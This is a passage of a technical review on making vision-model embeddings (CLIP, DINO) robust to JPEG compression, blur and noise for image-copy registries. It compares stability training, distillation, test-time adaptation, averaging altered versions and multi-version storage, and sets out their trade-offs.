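$$L_0(x)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big),$$

where *L*₀ is the loss for the network's normal task, *x*′ is a copy of the image with added Gaussian noise, *D* measures the difference between the two outputs, and α sets the weight of the stability term.

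The task loss uses only clean images. When the researchers also applied it to noisy images, the network became worse at ranking similar pictures. Its score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 at a noise level of 0.1 and to 5,065 at 0.2.

The task loss also prevents collapse. For ranking, each training example consists of a query *q*, a similar image *p* and a less similar image *n*, and the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;g+D(q,p)-D(q,n)\big)$$

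for some fixed *g* > 0. If all images had the same embedding, both distances would be 0 and every example would cost *g*. The later method of Liu and colleagues replaces this task loss with the old encoder's embeddings, so it doesn't need the original training data.

Zheng and colleagues tested the ranking network on 650,000 images and copies saved at JPEG quality 50. Stability training raised the share of image-copy pairs with embeddings less than 0.1 apart from 76% to 86%. With the threshold set so that 98% of reported matches were correct, the share of copies the network found rose by 3 percentage points. All the embeddings can't simply have moved closer together, because that would also have produced more false matches.

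The same training gave these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The gain at quality 50 is close to the estimate for CLIP above. Only severe compression leaves much accuracy to recover.

### Learning from a frozen teacher

Distillation can prevent collapse by giving the model a fixed target. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) starts with two copies of a DINO transformer. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen and receives clean images. The other, the student, receives distorted versions and learns to reproduce the teacher's class token, patch vectors and attention weights. The teacher's outputs differ from image to image, so the student can't match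 them by giving every image the same output.

After further training with labels on 100 ImageNet classes, the student was 83.9% accurate under heavy blur and 84.6% under heavy noise. The same transformer trained only with labels reached 80.1% and 82.6%. Matching only the class token, the whole-image target, gave 83.6% and 84.1%, which is most of the gain.

This design could suit a registry, because the student's embedding of an edited copy should be close to the old encoder's embedding of the original, which the registry already stores. But the distortions were much stronger than routine edits and didn't include JPEG compression. The method also needs a separate encoder for each type of distortion.

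A frozen copy can protect an encoder during other kinds of fine-tuning too. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) penalises the squared distance between the new and old embeddings to stop a small dataset from distorting CLIP's embedding space. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so this penalty is equivalent to the utility term.

Training a model to resist deliberate attacks lowers its accuracy much more than training it to resist JPEG compression. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that fine-tuning CLIP against adversarial perturbations lowers accuracy on clean images by about 20%.

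### Edits that were not in the training

An encoder trained to ignore JPEG compression may still respond to other edits. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 classifier on 10,000 blurred ImageNet images. With the strongest blur, accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, but accuracy on noisy images hardly changed. Training on noise didn't help with blur either. Neither kind of training noticeably changed accuracy on clean images. The test sets had only 1,000 images, so a benefit of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

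The classifier also improved on edited images without steadier representations. The cosine similarities between second-to-last-layer features of original and blurred pictures had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, trained only with noise and improved results on JPEG compression, thumbnails and crops. Similarity between edits may explain the difference. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) found that training on altered images helps most against corruptions that look similar to the alterations. JPEG errors look more like noise than blur does. By this reasoning, a CLIP model fine-tuned on JPEG images might become steadier under noise or another compression format, but there is little reason to expect the same under brightening.

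The training objective matters too. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) found that stability training helped against a broader range of unfamiliar distortions than training a network to do its task on edited images. The latter sometimes made the network worse at handling distortions it hadn't seen.

Researchers can test whether steadiness carries over to new edits by leaving some edits out of training. *BIRD* (2025) trains on 15 corruptions and tests on four others, one each from the noise, blur, weather and digital families. This test is lenient because some of the four closely resemble corruptions used in training. Gaussian blur, for example, is similar to defocus blur.

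### Adapting the model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a few of a model's parameters as unlabelled images arrive. The simplest objective makes each prediction more confident by minimising its entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class *c*. This can make the model collapse to predicting one class for every image, because doing so with complete confidence gives an entropy of zero.

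Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, found signs of this on CIFAR-10. After entropy minimisation, CLIP put about a quarter of its predictions in one of the ten classes. Their own method minimises

$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)-H(\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction for a batch of *B* images. If every image gets the same class, both parts are zero. If the model is confident but its predictions are spread over many classes, the result is well below zero, so variety lowers the loss. The method leaves the least confident 5% of images out of the first part and averages CLIP's class scores with scores from a frozen DINOv2. It also lowers the scores of classes that the model has been predicting too often.

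At the strongest level of ImageNet-C, the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 rose from 24.5% to 36.9%, and its accuracy on JPEG images rose from 33.3% to 43.8%. Entropy minimisation alone reached 25.2% on average and 36.0% on JPEG images. The standard code saves these JPEG images at quality 7, so the JPEG gains are weak evidence about photographs saved at quality 80. Replacing DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3 made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

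*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods under the same conditions. The best one raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 35.0% by adjusting normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network. But updates that accumulate are risky. When a method that tunes the text prompt ran without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and eventually to about 3%.

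*Uniformity First* (2025) found that naming the corruption in CLIP's text prompts also helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Adaptation is a poor fit for registries. The stored embeddings come from the unadapted model, and a new image's embedding would depend on what other people had just uploaded, so the same file might match one day and not the next. *Test-Time Adaptation with Query-Dependent Residuals for Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) avoids part of this problem by adapting the query and leaving the encoder and stored embeddings unchanged. But its queries are text, so it provides no evidence about edited images.

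### Averaging over altered versions

A system can also alter the incoming image in several ways, for instance by cropping it, and average the embeddings. This reduces random variation between the versions but not a shift they all share. Suppose that version *i* has the embedding $q+t+e_i$, where *q* is the ideal embedding, *t* is the shift from an earlier edit, and $e_i$ is random with an average squared length of σ². If the random parts are independent, the average of *n* versions has a mean squared distance from *q* of

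$$\|t\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If ‖*t*‖ and σ are both 0.10, one version is typically 0.141 from *q*. Averaging 16 versions reduces the distance only to 0.103. Every crop of a compressed photo is still compressed, so averaging reduces sensitivity to framing more than sensitivity to JPEG compression.

*Mint* provides a comparison. It tests two methods that combine altered versions, VTE and Zero, against its own method, which adapts CLIP's normalisation layers to keep different classes apart. These are accuracies for CLIP ViT-L/14 at the strongest level of ImageNet-C. The times are for 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with a smaller CLIP model:

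| Method | JPEG | Contrast | Gaussian noise | All 15 corruptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 42.2% | 35.1% | 27.4% | 39.6% | 21 s |
| VTE | 46.5% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 40.2% | 585 s |
| Zero | 47.4% | 44.9% | 24.1% | 40.9% | 590 s |
| Adapted normalisation | 54.6% | 48.9% | 33.0% | 47.0% | 67 s |

Combining versions of an image helped with JPEG compression and contrast but worsened results on noisy images. It also took about 28 times as long as unchanged CLIP. With the smaller ViT-B/16, Huang and colleagues found that Zero lowered average accuracy from 25.5% to 23.0%. Averaging therefore needs to be tested separately on each edit and encoder.

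### Storing several versions of each image

A registry can embed each original at several JPEG qualities and brightness levels and accept a query that matches any of the resulting embeddings. The encoder stays the same, and all the extra embedding happens at registration.

This should also reduce errors that occur when only wrong images share the query's processing, as in the neg-same set-up. If the registry holds every image at every common setting, it also has a version of the correct image with that processing.

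A few versions may be enough for JPEG. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, sampling more than five evenly spaced qualities hardly increased DivergenceRadius, so the settings in between didn't move the embedding much farther out. But a match requires the embedding at each of those settings to lie close to a stored one, and this result doesn't guarantee that. Covering combinations of edits takes more versions, since five settings each for JPEG, brightness and contrast give 125.

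Extra versions also create more chances for a false match. With *N* images, *m* versions of each and a false-match rate of *p* per comparison, an unregistered image produces up to *Nmp* false matches. Storing six versions may therefore require a rate up to six times lower to keep false matches from increasing. In the product-photo test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, reducing the false-match rate tenfold lowered the success rate by 1.5 points for SSCD and 4.1 for the small DINOv2. Storing six versions would be worthwhile if it recovered more than about four points of missed copies. It would also increase storage for the base-size DINOv2 embeddings of 100 million images from about 0.3 to 1.8 terabytes.

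There is little direct evidence that this approach works for compression and tone changes. The closest result in that test is PDQ's gain of about five points when it also allowed for flips and quarter turns.

### Using one preprocessing pipeline

The simplest precaution is to decode, resize and normalise all images with the same code. This removes accidental differences between stored images and queries, but it can't undo an earlier edit.

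For example, suppose the JPEG coefficient for a block's finest pattern is 40 in a file saved at quality 90 and 0 in one saved at quality 50. If the registry re-saves both files at quality 90, the values are still 40 and 0. Re-saving both at quality 50 makes both values 0, but it discards detail from the quality-90 file. It also works only if the images are the same size and their 8-by-8 blocks line up.

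Shrinking all images to a small common size has a similar effect and a similar drawback. *LR0.FM* (2025) shows that when images are 16 or 32 pixels wide, the embeddings of different food classes overlap so much that they become indistinguishable.

The normalisation constants can also affect robustness. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traces much of the noise sensitivity of CLIP's transformers to these constants, and reports that the models became more robust with the constants from Google's Inception network. This may be partly because Inception's standard deviation is larger, at 0.5, so adding 20 to a red value changes the input by 0.16 instead of the 0.29 with CLIP's constants. The constants have to match the model, however, so operators can't simply swap them in a trained one.

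### What invariance can erase

An edit that one user makes to a picture may be the only difference between two other pictures. Each method therefore puts certain distinctions at risk:

| Method | What it may confuse or lose | Useful test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an edit | Originals that differ in the same way as edited copies do | Products in two colours, one scene at two exposures |
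| Test-time adaptation | Rare classes, or a batch with only one class | All the uploads from one event |
| Averaging crops | Layout and small details near the edge | Pictures that differ only in a corner logo |
| Storing several versions | A new image that resembles an edited version of another | Light and dark variants of a design |
| Fixed preprocessing | Fine detail | Labels that differ only in small print |

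Fine-tuning can also weaken the processing traces and fine detail that some detectors of AI-generated images use. Freezing the shared encoder can limit this loss and lets other applications keep using the original embeddings. *DINO-Detect* (2025) freezes DINOv3 and trains only small layers on top of it to ignore motion blur.

Before deployment, an operator can measure whether a change helps more than it harms. For each registered image *x* and edited copy *x*′, the useful number is the margin over the most similar wrong image:

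$$M(x)=\cos\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)-\max_{y\ne x}\cos\big(f(x'),f(y)\big).$$

Suppose the two cosines are 0.95 and 0.80 before fine-tuning, and 0.98 and 0.90 afterwards. Drift has fallen, but the margin has also shrunk, from 0.15 to 0.08. If the embeddings collapsed completely, both cosines would be 1 and the margin would be 0. A registry's operator also needs to set a new threshold for the changed encoder, using unregistered images, and count how many copies still pass it.

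Raw cosines can make embeddings look more stable than they are. For a test on bird photographs, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* reports an average cosine of 0.73 under the strongest corruptions and describes the embedding's direction as largely preserved, but accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. If different photographs have an average cosine of 0.47, a cosine of 0.73 is a relative drift of 0.71. Bird photographs are probably more similar to each other than that, which would make the relative drift higher.

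The operator should test each edit separately, including some that weren't used in training. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) does this for image search and estimates each edit's effect with a confidence interval. It counts a result as correct if it belongs to the same class as the query, so a search with a photo of one dog could return a different dog and still be counted as correct. A copy registry has to check that the result is the exact image.

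The pairs that must stay separate should come from the operator's own collection, because random photographs are too easy to tell apart. Many are needed because even if none of 300 randomly chosen pairs produces a false match, the true error rate for such pairs could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.
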